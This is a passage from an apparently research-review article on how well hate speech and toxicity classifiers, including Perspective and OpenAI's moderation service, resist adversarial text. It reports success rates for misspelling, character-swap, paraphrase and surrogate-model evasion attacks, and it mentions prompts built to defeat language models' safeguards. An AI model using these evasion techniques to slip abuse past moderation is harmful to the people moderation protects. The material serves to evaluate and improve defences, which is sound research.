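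| German HateCheck test | Ordinary data only | Plus 800 freely written posts | Plus 800 mostly translated posts | Plus all four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 96.4% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 82.1% |
| Missing letters | 90.7% | 87.8% | 97.8% | 94.3% |
| Missing spaces | 88.4% | 87.1% | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| Added spaces | 47.7% | 32.2% | 87.7% | 70.3% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 89.7% | 77.4% | 96.8% | 92.9% |
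| Neutral statements about groups | 35.7% | 82.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% |

The spelling tests contain only hateful posts, so a model can score higher just by flagging more posts. HateCheck's published examples also spell the group's name normally, so a model that reacts to such names can catch them easily. After training on the translated posts, about three quarters of which were hateful, the German model flagged almost every neutral statement, and all five spelling scores rose. All five fell after training on the freely written posts, which also greatly reduced the false positives.

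Training on the full collection improved the model's results on both neutral statements and four of the five spelling tests, which is better evidence of real progress. But the model caught fewer posts with swapped letters than before.

Newer test suites focus on implicit hate. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* describes two of them. SoftHateBench is a set of hostile arguments that comply with platform policies, and many systems that detect explicit hate miss these subtle arguments. SEA-HateCheck covers Southeast Asian languages, and its slang and implicit hate cause persistent failures.

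### Counterfactual edits and false positives

The label-reversing edits in these collections are also called counterfactual edits. Each edit produces a pair of nearly identical posts with different labels, so a classifier trained on both has to learn which difference matters. Vidgen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Samory and colleagues wrote 2,000 non-sexist posts to contrast with sexist ones and found that training BERT on them made it more robust.

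Counterfactual edits can also increase false positives. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), sexism and hate speech models trained on such edits flagged more harmless posts than models trained without them. The rate tended to be highest when the edits changed features central to the concept being detected. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) warns that a model may learn to rely on the names of groups and then flag posts by people who report having faced hate.

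For example, suppose an annotator changes "Immigrants are ruining this town" to "The council is ruining this town". Only the group differs, so the model learns that "immigrants" signals hate, and it may later flag "Immigrants opened a bakery in this town". If the annotator instead writes "Immigrants are enriching this town", the group stays the same and the model has to learn from the verb.

GAHD's fourth round, mostly counterfactual edits, reduced false positives instead. Adding 800 of its posts raised accuracy on neutral statements about protected groups from 36% to 94%. But the model then caught only 56% of direct threats, down from 94%, and did worse on all five spelling tests. About 60% of the round's posts were harmless, which may have made the model less likely to flag anything. Counterfactual edits can therefore lead to more false positives or more false negatives, depending on what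 the annotators change and how they balance the labels.

### Automatic attacks after training on human-written posts

*HateBench* scored LFTW, a RoBERTa model trained on Vidgen and colleagues' data, but did not attack it. LFTW's F1 on unaltered posts from language models was 0.825, the third highest of the eight classifiers. The researchers ran their five automatic attacks only against Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, with success rates from 73% to 98%. The 2026 reproduction also scored LFTW without attacking it.

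The closest available figures come from *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another text, contradicts it or does neither. People had already written three rounds of sentences to fool models at this task. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT on none, one or two of these rounds and measured how often various attacks fooled it.

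| Attack | No human-written rounds | Trained on round 1 | Trained on rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, round 1 | 78% | 56% | 47% |
| People, round 2 | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| People, round 3 | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| TextFooler | 96% | 98% | 94% |

Training on two rounds lowered the success rate of the unseen third round by nine percentage points but barely changed TextFooler's. The TextFooler figures are rough because they are consistent with a sample of only 51 sentences, the number out of 100 whose labels the researchers had judged correct. In a sample that size, one sentence accounts for about two percentage points. TextFooler was also altering sentences that people had written to fool a model, which already made a high success rate likely. The result is evidence against strong protection, but it does not rule out a modest benefit on ordinary text or in toxicity classification.

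HateCheck's spelling tests can fill only a small part of this gap. They check whether a classifier still catches a hateful statement after one fixed, fairly obvious misspelling, but they don't test it against an attack that searches for its weaknesses. They also include no synonyms or letters from other alphabets. As with the German model, a high score may just mean that the classifier flags too much.

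Conversely, Sinha and colleagues tested whether training on automatically altered posts helps a hate speech classifier handle adversarial posts written by people. They trained BERT on the first two rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' posts, then added automatic alterations of second-round posts to the training data and tested it on the human-written posts of later rounds.

| Training data | AUC, round 2 | AUC, round 3 | AUC, round 4 |
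|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Plus TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Plus BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Plus imitations of human posts | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Training on posts altered by TextFooler or BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to choose substitute words, helped slightly on the round those posts came from but not on later rounds. For the last row, the researchers trained a language model on the human-written attacks and steered each word it generated towards the intended label. Its output mostly recombined phrases from the original posts. The gain of 0.02 on later rounds is about equal to the standard error over three training runs, so it is weak evidence that imitating human-written attacks helps against hate speech.

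The same method worked much better on the inference task, raising accuracy on second-round sentences from 32.5% to 43.4%, whereas adding TextFooler's output lowered it to 27.9%. Wrong labels may partly explain TextFooler's result, since only 51% of its altered sentences still had the correct label, compared with 78% of the imitations. But a simpler imitation method raised accuracy to 39.1% with only 39% correct labels, so label quality cannot be the whole explanation.

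### Overfitting to the model or to the annotators

Because annotators look for the weaknesses of one model, their posts may reflect quirks that other models lack. Some evidence fits this objection. In Vidgen and colleagues' study, training on the first round of posts brought no improvement on the third and fourth. In the inference task, people wrote the first round against BERT and the later rounds against RoBERTa. After training on the first round, third-round attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

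In the third and fourth rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' data, training on a round's own posts did not give the best results on that round's test posts. A model trained only on the second round scored 77.4 on third-round test posts and 74.9 on fourth-round test posts, while models trained only on the matching rounds scored 74.1 and 69.6. If the posts mainly captured the quirks of the model they targeted, the models trained on the matching rounds should have scored higher.

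The posts are also useful for training other models. DeBERTa was trained on text that people had written to fool RoBERTa, and it correctly labelled 83% of the test posts from the four text rounds.

Vidgen and colleagues found more direct evidence that the model overfit to the annotators. When they held out all posts by some annotators, performance on the second round dropped substantially. Annotators had also reused sentence templates, changing only the name of the group, and the model quickly learned to classify these posts. The researchers then banned templates and made sure every test set included posts by annotators who were absent from the training data.

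More varied material also seems to help. Adding 800 posts drawn from all four GAHD rounds raised accuracy on German HateCheck by ten percentage points, while adding 800 freely written posts raised it by three. But the organisers' rules still limit what a varied collection covers. Goldzycher and colleagues told annotators to write clear-cut cases and avoid the grey area in the definition of hate speech, where someone trying to get past a moderator has good reason to write.

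## Evidence from real users' edits and from moderation services in use

Attack programs produce many edits that people hardly ever use. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) listed the ways the TextBugger attack would alter some 3,000 offensive words, and found only 7% of the altered spellings in 34 million real news comments. A classifier trained on TextBugger's output therefore learns largely from spellings that few people type. Training on spellings that people do type helps more against real edits, but much of the benefit disappears when the attacker can also use machine-made edits. Tests of moderation services in use show that vendors have fixed some old weaknesses, but new attacks kept working. Outsiders cannot tell how the vendors made the fixes.

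### How researchers collected real edits

Le and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 altered words from 18 million texts in nine data sets, including tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and news comments, and search queries. The people who wrote these words had their own reasons for altering them, unlike annotators who are asked to write posts that fool a model. The extraction program, ANTHRO, relies on altered words usually sounding like the original. It gives each word a code based on its sound, so "republican" and "republikan" get the same code, and it treats look-alikes such as "0" and "O" as the same letter. To find altered versions of a word, it looks up every string with the same code and keeps those within a set number of character changes.

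People repeat letters, add hyphens, or capitalise part of a word to highlight another word inside it, as in "democRATs". Such wordplay depends on context and is hard to generate by rule. The table shows what share of each program's altered offensive words also appeared in real comments.

| Program | Reddit | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER (accented letters) | 3.2% | 0.1% |
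| DeepWordBug (look-alike characters in this test) | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Reddit figures cover only five offensive words and only edits that at least 50 commenters had used. ANTHRO's high shares are unsurprising because its edits came from similar comments. TextBugger's low share in news comments matters more because Bespalov and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both included TextBugger among their training attacks.

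Not every edit in the collection is an attempt at evasion. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, write that people alter words to get past a filter, attract attention or make a joke. They also point out that ANTHRO sometimes matches two ordinary words that merely sound alike, such as "maim" and "mam".

The collection also omits any altered posts that a site removed before researchers copied the data. The abusive edits that remain on a well-moderated site are the ones its moderation missed, so they will tend to look harder to detect than a typical attempt. On a site with little moderation, people have less reason to disguise anything. Counts of surviving edits therefore can't show how often people try to evade a filter or how often they succeed.

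### How well classifiers catch real edits

Ye and colleagues built a test set of 2,120 sentences by putting real users' edits into other people's comments. They used a BERT model to find the word that most affected the score of each toxic comment they took from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. A program then replaced that word with an altered version from ANTHRO's collection, favouring rarer kinds of edit to make the test more varied.

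Five crowdworkers compared each sentence with its original, and had to click on the altered word and rate how well it could stand in for the normal spelling. Ye and colleagues dropped the sentences whose altered word the workers failed to locate, which left 1,707, and of these kept the 1,339 that the workers rated highly. The workers accepted 89% of edits that used capitals to add a second meaning, but rejected more than 30% of those that dropped letters or used special characters. This suggests that some edits real users type are hard for other people to read, at least outside their original setting.

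All the sentences are toxic, so accuracy is the share caught. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81% of the original sentences and 67% of the altered ones. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets did best on the originals, at 92%, but on the altered sentences it did no better than BERT, which caught 56%. BERT may have been at a disadvantage, because a BERT model chose which words to alter. The test is also static, and each sentence contains only one edit, so a person who kept trying could probably evade the classifiers more often.

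### Transfer between machine-made and real edits

Neither study tested a toxicity classifier trained on machine-made edits. The nearest evidence concerns NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector that Le and colleagues placed in front of their classifiers. They say it relies on common misspellings and on synthetic ones made by randomly rearranging characters. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa on three data sets, after removing accents and look-alike characters. Adding NeuSpell lowered TextBugger's average success rate from 81% to 66%, but lowered that of ANTHRO, which uses edits written by people, only from 81% to 74%, about half the reduction.

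NeuSpell also restored only 58% of the altered words in Ye and colleagues' test set, and 29% of those with repeated letters. The overall figure would be lower without the edits that only change capitals, which are easy to undo because the test ignored capitals when comparing corrected words with the originals. NeuSpell is a spelling corrector, and a toxicity classifier can sometimes use the rest of the sentence when it fails to recognise a word. But these results give little reason to expect that training on synthetic misspellings covers real ones.

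To test the opposite direction, Le and colleagues extracted real edits from 34 million news comments and trained a BERT classifier on an equal mix of ordinary and altered posts. They attacked it with ANTHRO's edits, which came from other texts, and with a combined attack that could choose between ANTHRO's and TextBugger's edits for each word. They also tested a model that reads only the sound codes of words. The table gives attack success rates.

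| Data and attack | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on real edits | Sound-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, real edits | 72% | 41% | 14% |
| Toxic comments, real and machine-made edits | 82% | 72% | 86% |
| Personal attacks, real edits | 71% | 35% | 15% |
| Personal attacks, real and machine-made edits | 88% | 67% | 92% |

Training on real edits reduced the number of successful real edits by 43% to 51%, but reduced the number of successful combined attacks by only 12% to 24%. On a third data set, of hateful tweets, it lowered the success rate of real edits from 82% to 30%.

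The combined attack allows only a rough estimate of how well machine-made edits work alone. TextBugger alone fooled the ordinary BERT on 76% of toxic comments and 78% of personal attacks. It can hardly do better alone than with ANTHRO's help, so after training its success rate should be at most about 72% on toxic comments and 67% on personal attacks. Training on real edits therefore seems to give some protection against machine-made ones. Yet the classifier missed many posts it had caught under ANTHRO alone once the attacker could add TextBugger's edits, so the protection is far from complete.

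Even the test against real users' edits included many spellings from the training data, although the training and attack texts did not overlap. More than half of ANTHRO's altered offensive words also appear in a collection of 34 million news comments, apparently the same one that Le and colleagues used for training.

The sound-based model resisted real users' edits best because those edits preserve the sound of a word. It did worse than an ordinary BERT once the attacker could use edits that change the sound, so an attacker who knew about such a narrow defence would have an obvious way around it.

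### Attacks on Perspective since 2017

Perspective has the longest public record of attacks. In February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues altered nine sentences from its test page, and every toxicity score fell from 79% or more to 20% or less. They had chosen alterations that worked, and noticed that Perspective was somewhat more resistant to random misspellings.

Gröndahl and colleagues entered the same altered sentences in 2018 and got scores between 0.38 and 0.94, so Jigsaw had evidently changed the model. Perspective would have caught eight of the nine at a threshold of 0.5, but only three at Coral's default of 0.8. Gröndahl and colleagues then tried a new combination, changing word boundaries and adding a harmless word. All nine sentences scored 0.37 or less, a range Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic.

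Experiments on research classifiers by Gröndahl and colleagues suggest why a fix for one attack might not work against a new one. Training a character-based model on typos raised its F1 for hateful posts with typos from 0.60 to 0.71, close to its 0.75 on unaltered posts. But word-based models scored close to zero on posts with all the spaces removed, even after training on such posts, because each post became a single unknown word. The researchers trained and tested on one kind of edit at a time, so they did not measure whether training on one kind helps against another.

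Ye and colleagues repeated two of the 2017 alterations in 2022. Together, the three studies give this record:

| Altered insult | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Idiot" with a doubled letter | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| "Moron" with punctuation inside it | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

They also repeated two attacks from 2019. Perspective's score for a sentence with one letter of a profanity changed rose from 0.07 to 0.55, and its score for a sentence with look-alike characters rose from 0.27 to 0.74. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would still have allowed both. Because Jigsaw could read the published examples, the higher scores may overstate how well Perspective handled similar unpublished alterations.

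Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments with less familiar edits. Perspective scored 95% on the unaltered comments, 90% when a quarter of the words had random edits taken from real users, and 82% when half did. The score fell to 12% under the combined attack, which searched real and machine-made edits for the most damaging ones. Le and colleagues call these figures precision, but since every comment was toxic, they are probably the share caught.

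Jigsaw introduced a new model in 2022, but other weaknesses remained. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested the updated service on a benchmark of toxic language that detectors had previously missed and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) goes further, claiming that Perspective has not improved significantly since Hosseini and colleagues' paper. The retests of 2018 and 2022 contradict this for misspellings. The claim may be fairer for negation, which is the subject of *Not-in-Perspective*. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the insults in nine sentences in 2017, all nine still scored between 65% and 84%, and the later retests did not cover those errors.

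### Repeating the HateBench attacks

*HateBench* tested Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service more systematically, and *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated the test in 2026, first on the same 120 hateful posts and then on a new sample of 120 from the same collection. By then OpenAI had replaced the older version of its service. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Perspective, original study | Perspective, repeated | Perspective, new posts | OpenAI, older version | OpenAI, newer version |
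|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78% | 77% | 72% | 73% | 71% |
| TextBugger | 85% | 87% | 77% | 83% | 77% |
| PWWS | 93% | 93% | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| TextFooler | 97% | 97% | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 85% | 86% | 77% | 95% | 82% |
| Paraphrase | 82% | 85% | 80% | 94% | 92% |

The second team's results for Perspective differed from the originals by less than three points. The team did not know whether Jigsaw had updated the model between the studies, but the close match suggests that any update had little effect on these attacks. The results for TweetHate, which the team could run locally, differed by up to five points. The first team had reported its results to both companies, which acknowledged them.

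On the new sample, success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were about six points lower on average. The second team attributes this partly to how the first team chose its posts. The first team had used a much lower threshold for OpenAI's service when selecting posts than when testing them, so six of the 120 counted as benign before any alteration. The other two classifiers' thresholds had no such mismatch, so their results could have been affected only indirectly, if posts that were borderline for OpenAI's service were also easier to get past them. With 120 posts, chance could also explain some of the difference.

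OpenAI's newer version did better against five of the six attacks. It improved most, by 13 points, against the TextFooler variant that leaves group names unchanged. This is encouraging because posts altered that way are the most likely to remain hateful. The unrestricted TextFooler often changes whom a post is about, so a classifier may be right to let the result through.

This problem is worse for the paraphrase attack. In the original study, reviewers judged only 35% to 44% of its successful rewrites to be as hateful as before. Its high success rates are therefore much weaker evidence of evasion than those of the word-substitution attacks. However, it needs far fewer queries, averaging 11 to 19 per post compared with more than 200 for TextFooler.

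These attacks also need the classifier's score after every change, but users of a real site rarely see that score and may lose their accounts after too many tries. At Perspective's free limit of one request per second, TextFooler took more than five minutes per post. Attackers can avoid the repeated queries by preparing posts on a local imitation of the classifier, and this also still worked in 2026, though less well. With the better of two imitations, 42% of the original posts got past Perspective, down from 47% in the first study, and 27% got past OpenAI's newer version, compared with 33% for the older one.

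### Hate written by newer language models

*HateBench* also measured how well classifiers recognise abuse written in the style of language models, a style older classifiers had not encountered. The researchers asked six models to write about 34 identity groups, sometimes with instructions designed to defeat the models' safeguards. Three people labelled the results. After the team removed refusals, 7,838 texts remained, and slightly less than half of these were hateful.

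Perspective's F1 fell from 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.62 on text from GPT-4, and the F1 of OpenAI's service fell from 0.91 to 0.66. Much of this decline came from false positives caused by GPT-4's style. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and the share of harmless texts that Perspective labelled correctly fell from 82% to 46%. TweetHate's F1 fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, so not all classifiers had this problem.

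The second team found a similar gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it rescored the original texts. It also generated new texts with the same six models and three others. This time GPT-4 wrote nothing hateful. Of the added models, only Mistral-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, wrote hateful text, while GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote none. The paper nevertheless concludes that detectors do worse on text from models such as GPT-5. Because GPT-5-nano wrote nothing hateful, the paper's data can show false positives on that model but not missed hate.

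Across the entire new collection, OpenAI's newer service had the highest F1, at 0.89, followed by Perspective at 0.83. The researchers suspect that the labelling favoured OpenAI's service, because another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, had labelled the texts. GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 900 texts. The attacks remained effective on hateful posts from the new collection, where TextFooler succeeded on 92% of posts against Perspective and 97% against OpenAI's newer service.

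### What vendors disclose about retraining

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public account of how a vendor retrained a service. The model Jigsaw introduced that year reads bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and has no fixed vocabulary. A misspelled word therefore can't become an unknown token, and still shares most of its bytes with the original.

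Lees and colleagues first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text, averaging 20 bytes. Half of the text came from a general web collection and half from 4.6 billion messages and comments, including some that client sites had sent to Perspective. They then trained it to score toxicity on 38 million records, also from live traffic, which Jigsaw translated into several languages and had people label.

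Live traffic can include evasions that are missing from collections of surviving posts, because sites often send a comment to Perspective before deciding whether to publish it. If labellers recognised a disguised insult that moderators later removed, the next model could still learn from it under the correct label. But in describing this data set, Lees and colleagues mention only traffic, translation and human labels, not attacks run against the model to find its weak points. They report better results against deliberate alterations and describe the work as ongoing.

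OpenAI's improvement is harder to explain. The second HateBench team tested a version dated September 2024, four months before *HateBench* appeared, so OpenAI probably did not make the improvement in response to the published results. OpenAI could have received a private warning earlier. The first team could not list the architecture or training data of OpenAI's service.

An outside test of such a service therefore measures the whole product on one day, at one threshold. When a misspelling that once fooled Perspective stops working, Jigsaw may have trained on altered posts, changed how the model processes text or added a spelling filter. An attack that succeeds may have defeated adversarial training, or the vendor may never have used any. The same uncertainty applies to the moderation tools that missed stored attacks in *TaeBench*. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, researchers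 would need two versions of a service that are identical except for that training, and no vendor appears to have offered them.

Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to check whether the attacks described here still work on it. Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw changed its models without disclosing the updates, which already makes results from different years hard to compare.

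## Tests on other platforms and other targets of hate

To learn whether adversarial training helps with a platform or target of hate absent from the training data, researchers need to train the same model with and without adversarial data, then test both versions on posts from that platform or about that target. Most cross-dataset studies train only an ordinary classifier on one data set and test it on another. This shows how much accuracy the classifier loses, but not whether adversarial data would have prevented the loss.

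The few studies that compare classifiers with and without adversarial training found that it improved results on new data. But training on statements written to fool a classifier helped no more consistently than training on an equal number of ordinary machine-written ones. Training on a hate speech test suite helped a model with target groups it had not seen in training, but made it worse on ordinary tweets.

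### How much ordinary classifiers lose

Yin and Zubiaga's review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), describes two models whose macro F1 fell by more than 30 points from one set of tweets to another. Since all the posts came from Twitter, a change of platform cannot explain the drop.

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on each of three data sets and tested it on the other two. Davidson and HatEval contain tweets, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. BERT's AUC averaged 0.672, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama 3, a general language model with eight billion parameters, averaged 0.874 when they asked it whether each post was hate speech.

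They then trained BERT further on posts from the new data set. People labeled 2,000 of these posts, and a model labeled many of the rest. The table averages the results for each test set. The last column uses the best of several methods, chosen by test score, so it slightly overstates performance.

| Test data | BERT trained on another data set | Llama 3 | BERT with 2,000 human labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
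| Davidson | 0.658 | 0.945 | 0.972 |
| HateXplain | 0.680 | 0.877 | 0.901 |
| HatEval | 0.680 | 0.799 | 0.868 |

Llama 3 did well on the Davidson tweets without training on any of their labels, so what counts as hate there can mostly be inferred without them. BERT's low score on those tweets therefore probably reflects trouble with unfamiliar language. On HatEval, however, BERT overtook Llama 3 after training on that dataset's labels, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in labelling habits that cannot be inferred without seeing the labels.

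Llama 3 may have been trained on these public data sets. But OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, had almost the same average, 0.873. It also scored 0.870 on the ToxiGen statements that did not match its training data.

### Differences in labelling

The data sets define hate speech differently. Shubeli and colleagues counted a Davidson tweet as hateful if most annotators called it offensive and at least one called it hateful. Such tweets make up 70% of the hateful class. In HateXplain, they counted posts as harmless when the annotators reached no majority. A classifier trained on Davidson and tested on HateXplain is therefore tested against a stricter definition of hate, even where people write in the same way.

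Among Llama 3's most confident labels, 7% differed from the human labels in Davidson, 24% in HatEval and 35% in HateXplain. In HateXplain, 99% of these disagreements were posts that Llama 3 labeled hateful and the human annotators did not.

Labelling can also differ within a data set. In HatEval, tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labelled hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets. With 2,000 human labels, BERT scored about 0.87 on tweets that Shubeli and colleagues set aside from the training set, but only 0.66 to 0.68 on the official test set.

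Other recent work reaches similar conclusions. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes poor transfer to varying definitions and to shortcuts that models learn from particular data sets, and *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) notes that different guidelines can worsen a model's performance on data it was not trained on. The way researchers find posts also affects transfer. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) uses a collection built by searching for words about identity. Harmless posts make up only 12% of its English test set, 20% of the French and 27% of the Arabic, and this imbalance largely determined how well classifiers transferred between languages.

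Adversarial data also follow particular labelling rules. If training on adversarial data improves a model's results on another platform's data set, the model may have become harder to fool, or the two data sets may define hate in similar ways.

### Training on machine-written statements

In *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen and colleagues compared classifiers before and after training on machine-written statements. They gave the language model GPT-3 toxic or harmless statements about one of 13 minority groups and had it write more. Of the 274,186 statements it produced, 98% contain no profanity.

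GPT-3 wrote most of the statements in the ordinary way. For 14,174 others, a method called ALICE steered it towards text that would fool HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. ALICE builds several candidate sentences word by word and ranks them by

0.5 × log p(next word) + 0.5 × log p(wrong label)

GPT-3 supplies the first probability, which keeps the text fluent. HateBERT supplies the second, the probability of the wrong label, which is high when HateBERT misclassifies the text. When the text follows toxic examples, the wrong label is "benign".

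Hartvigsen and colleagues trained HateBERT and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on ordinary statements, on an equal number of ALICE statements, and on both together. They tested the classifiers on three sets of human-written posts. Social Bias Frames comes from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and Implicit Hate comes from Twitter. DynaHate contains the posts that Vidgen and colleagues collected from annotators trying to fool a model. The table gives AUC.

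| Classifier and test data | No added training | Ordinary statements | ALICE statements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| HateBERT, Implicit Hate | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| HateBERT, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| HateBERT, ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa, Social Bias Frames | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, Implicit Hate | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
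| RoBERTa, DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Training on both types of statement raised the average AUC on human-written posts from 0.56 to 0.68 for HateBERT and from 0.57 to 0.63 for RoBERTa. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so these gains did not come just from flagging more posts. But the gains on ToxiGen's own test statements were three to six times as large, so testing only on new statements from the same generator would greatly overstate the benefit elsewhere.

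The adversarial search itself contributed little. On human-written posts, training on ALICE statements rather than ordinary ones made HateBERT worse by 0.02 on average and RoBERTa better by 0.02. Training on both kinds of statements worked best, but the combined set was also twice as large.

Wrong labels may have hidden an advantage of the adversarial statements. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each training statement according to the examples given to GPT-3, not the statement's content. For 62 toxic prompts, people judged 68% of the statements generated without ALICE toxic, but only 40% of those generated with it. ALICE had often fooled the classifier by making the statement milder, so many of its "toxic" training statements were probably harmless or ambiguous.

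RoBERTa's score on DynaHate rose only to 0.54, barely better than chance, so training on machine-written attacks hardly helped it classify posts that people had written to fool a similar model. The test data differed from the training data more in authors and platforms than in targets, because ToxiGen's 13 groups include many that people commonly abuse online.

### Models trained on adversarial posts by people

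Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tested LFTW, the RoBERTa model trained on all four rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' posts, on four outside data sets. One of these, Measuring Hate Speech, contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The closest comparison without a stated adversarial component is Cardiff-RoBERTa, a Twitter model trained on 13 hate speech data sets. The table gives F1 scores.

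| Classifier | HateBench | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFTW | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 75.2 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| Detoxify | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.3 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 55.5 | 74.1 |

LFTW beat Detoxify on three of the four data sets, but Cardiff-RoBERTa beat LFTW on three. Training on posts that people wrote to fool a model therefore gave no clear advantage over training on 13 ordinary data sets. The comparison is loose because the models differ in more than their adversarial data, and some of those 13 data sets may overlap with the test data. A cleaner comparison would retrain Cardiff-RoBERTa with Vidgen and colleagues' posts added.

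Zhang and colleagues trained LFTW further on machine-written posts. They had eight language models write about 34 groups in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers, some of them modelled on real hateful posts from the forum 4chan. Six classifiers and language models other than LFTW, some of which had also written posts, voted on whether each post was hateful. Training on 67,452 of these posts, balanced between groups, raised LFTW's average F1 from 75.2 to 78.1. DeBERTa-v3, which had no earlier training on hate speech, reached 77.5 after training on the same posts.

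This was broad, ordinary training rather than adversarial training, because nobody selected these texts for having fooled a classifier. It nearly closed the gap between LFTW and Cardiff-RoBERTa. DeBERTa-v3's score also suggests that LFTW's earlier adversarial training added little when the training data was this varied, although the two models differ in design and size. Two of the four tests resemble the training data. HateBench covers the same 34 groups and consists of text from language models, and Zhang and colleagues chose their voting rule because it worked best on HateXplain.

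### HateCheck scores by group

HateCheck's templates change only the group's name, so differences between groups cannot come from disguised text or platform slang. Röttger and colleagues used 421 posts per group to test two BERT models, one trained on the Davidson tweets and the other on a larger set of tweets. Neither model had adversarial training. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Group | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, larger set | Perspective |
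|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% |

One of the two BERT models was least accurate for women, and the other for disabled people. The models have the same design, so the differences between them come mainly from their training tweets. Perspective was almost equally accurate for every group, despite its many false positives on HateCheck.

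Larger models also perform unevenly across target groups. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 on HateBench ranged from 92.8 for texts about Christians to 63.5 for texts about straight people. The wording of the texts differs between groups, so this comparison is less controlled than HateCheck's. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that vulnerability to word substitution also differs between groups.

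### Leaving one group out of training

Classifiers often fail to detect hate speech against a group absent from their training data. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT on hate speech against one group and tested it on hate speech against others. For each group, they drew equal amounts of hate speech from the same four data sets, so differences in platform and labelling rules should have had little effect on the result.

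F1 often fell from more than 70 on the group used in training to less than 40 on another group. The samples were 30% hateful posts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 46. Classifiers transferred better within a category, such as religion, than between categories, and did especially poorly from race or religion to gender and sexuality. Differences in the groups' social power mattered less. None of these classifiers had adversarial training.

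In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on tweets and compared it before and after further training on part of HateCheck, whose posts probe known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers. Each time, they left out one of the seven target groups, one of the 29 tests, or one of the 11 classes of tests. The five spelling tests form one class. When they left out only the test with swapped letters, the model could still learn from missing letters, but when they left out the whole class, it saw none of HateCheck's misspellings.

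Further training on HateCheck significantly improved accuracy on target groups left out of that training, and improved it less on tests left out. When whole classes of tests were left out, accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly. Luz de Araujo and Roth attribute the good results on new groups to HateCheck's templates, which use the same sentences for every group. The gain therefore applies to familiar sentences that name a new group, but may not extend to the ways people actually abuse that group.

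The same training significantly lowered macro F1 on ordinary tweets. One harmless tweet, written with a space between every letter, was a request for a scholarship. The model gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before training on HateCheck and a 1% probability afterwards. HateCheck uses such spacing only in hateful posts, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

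### Why misspellings transfer better than stereotypes

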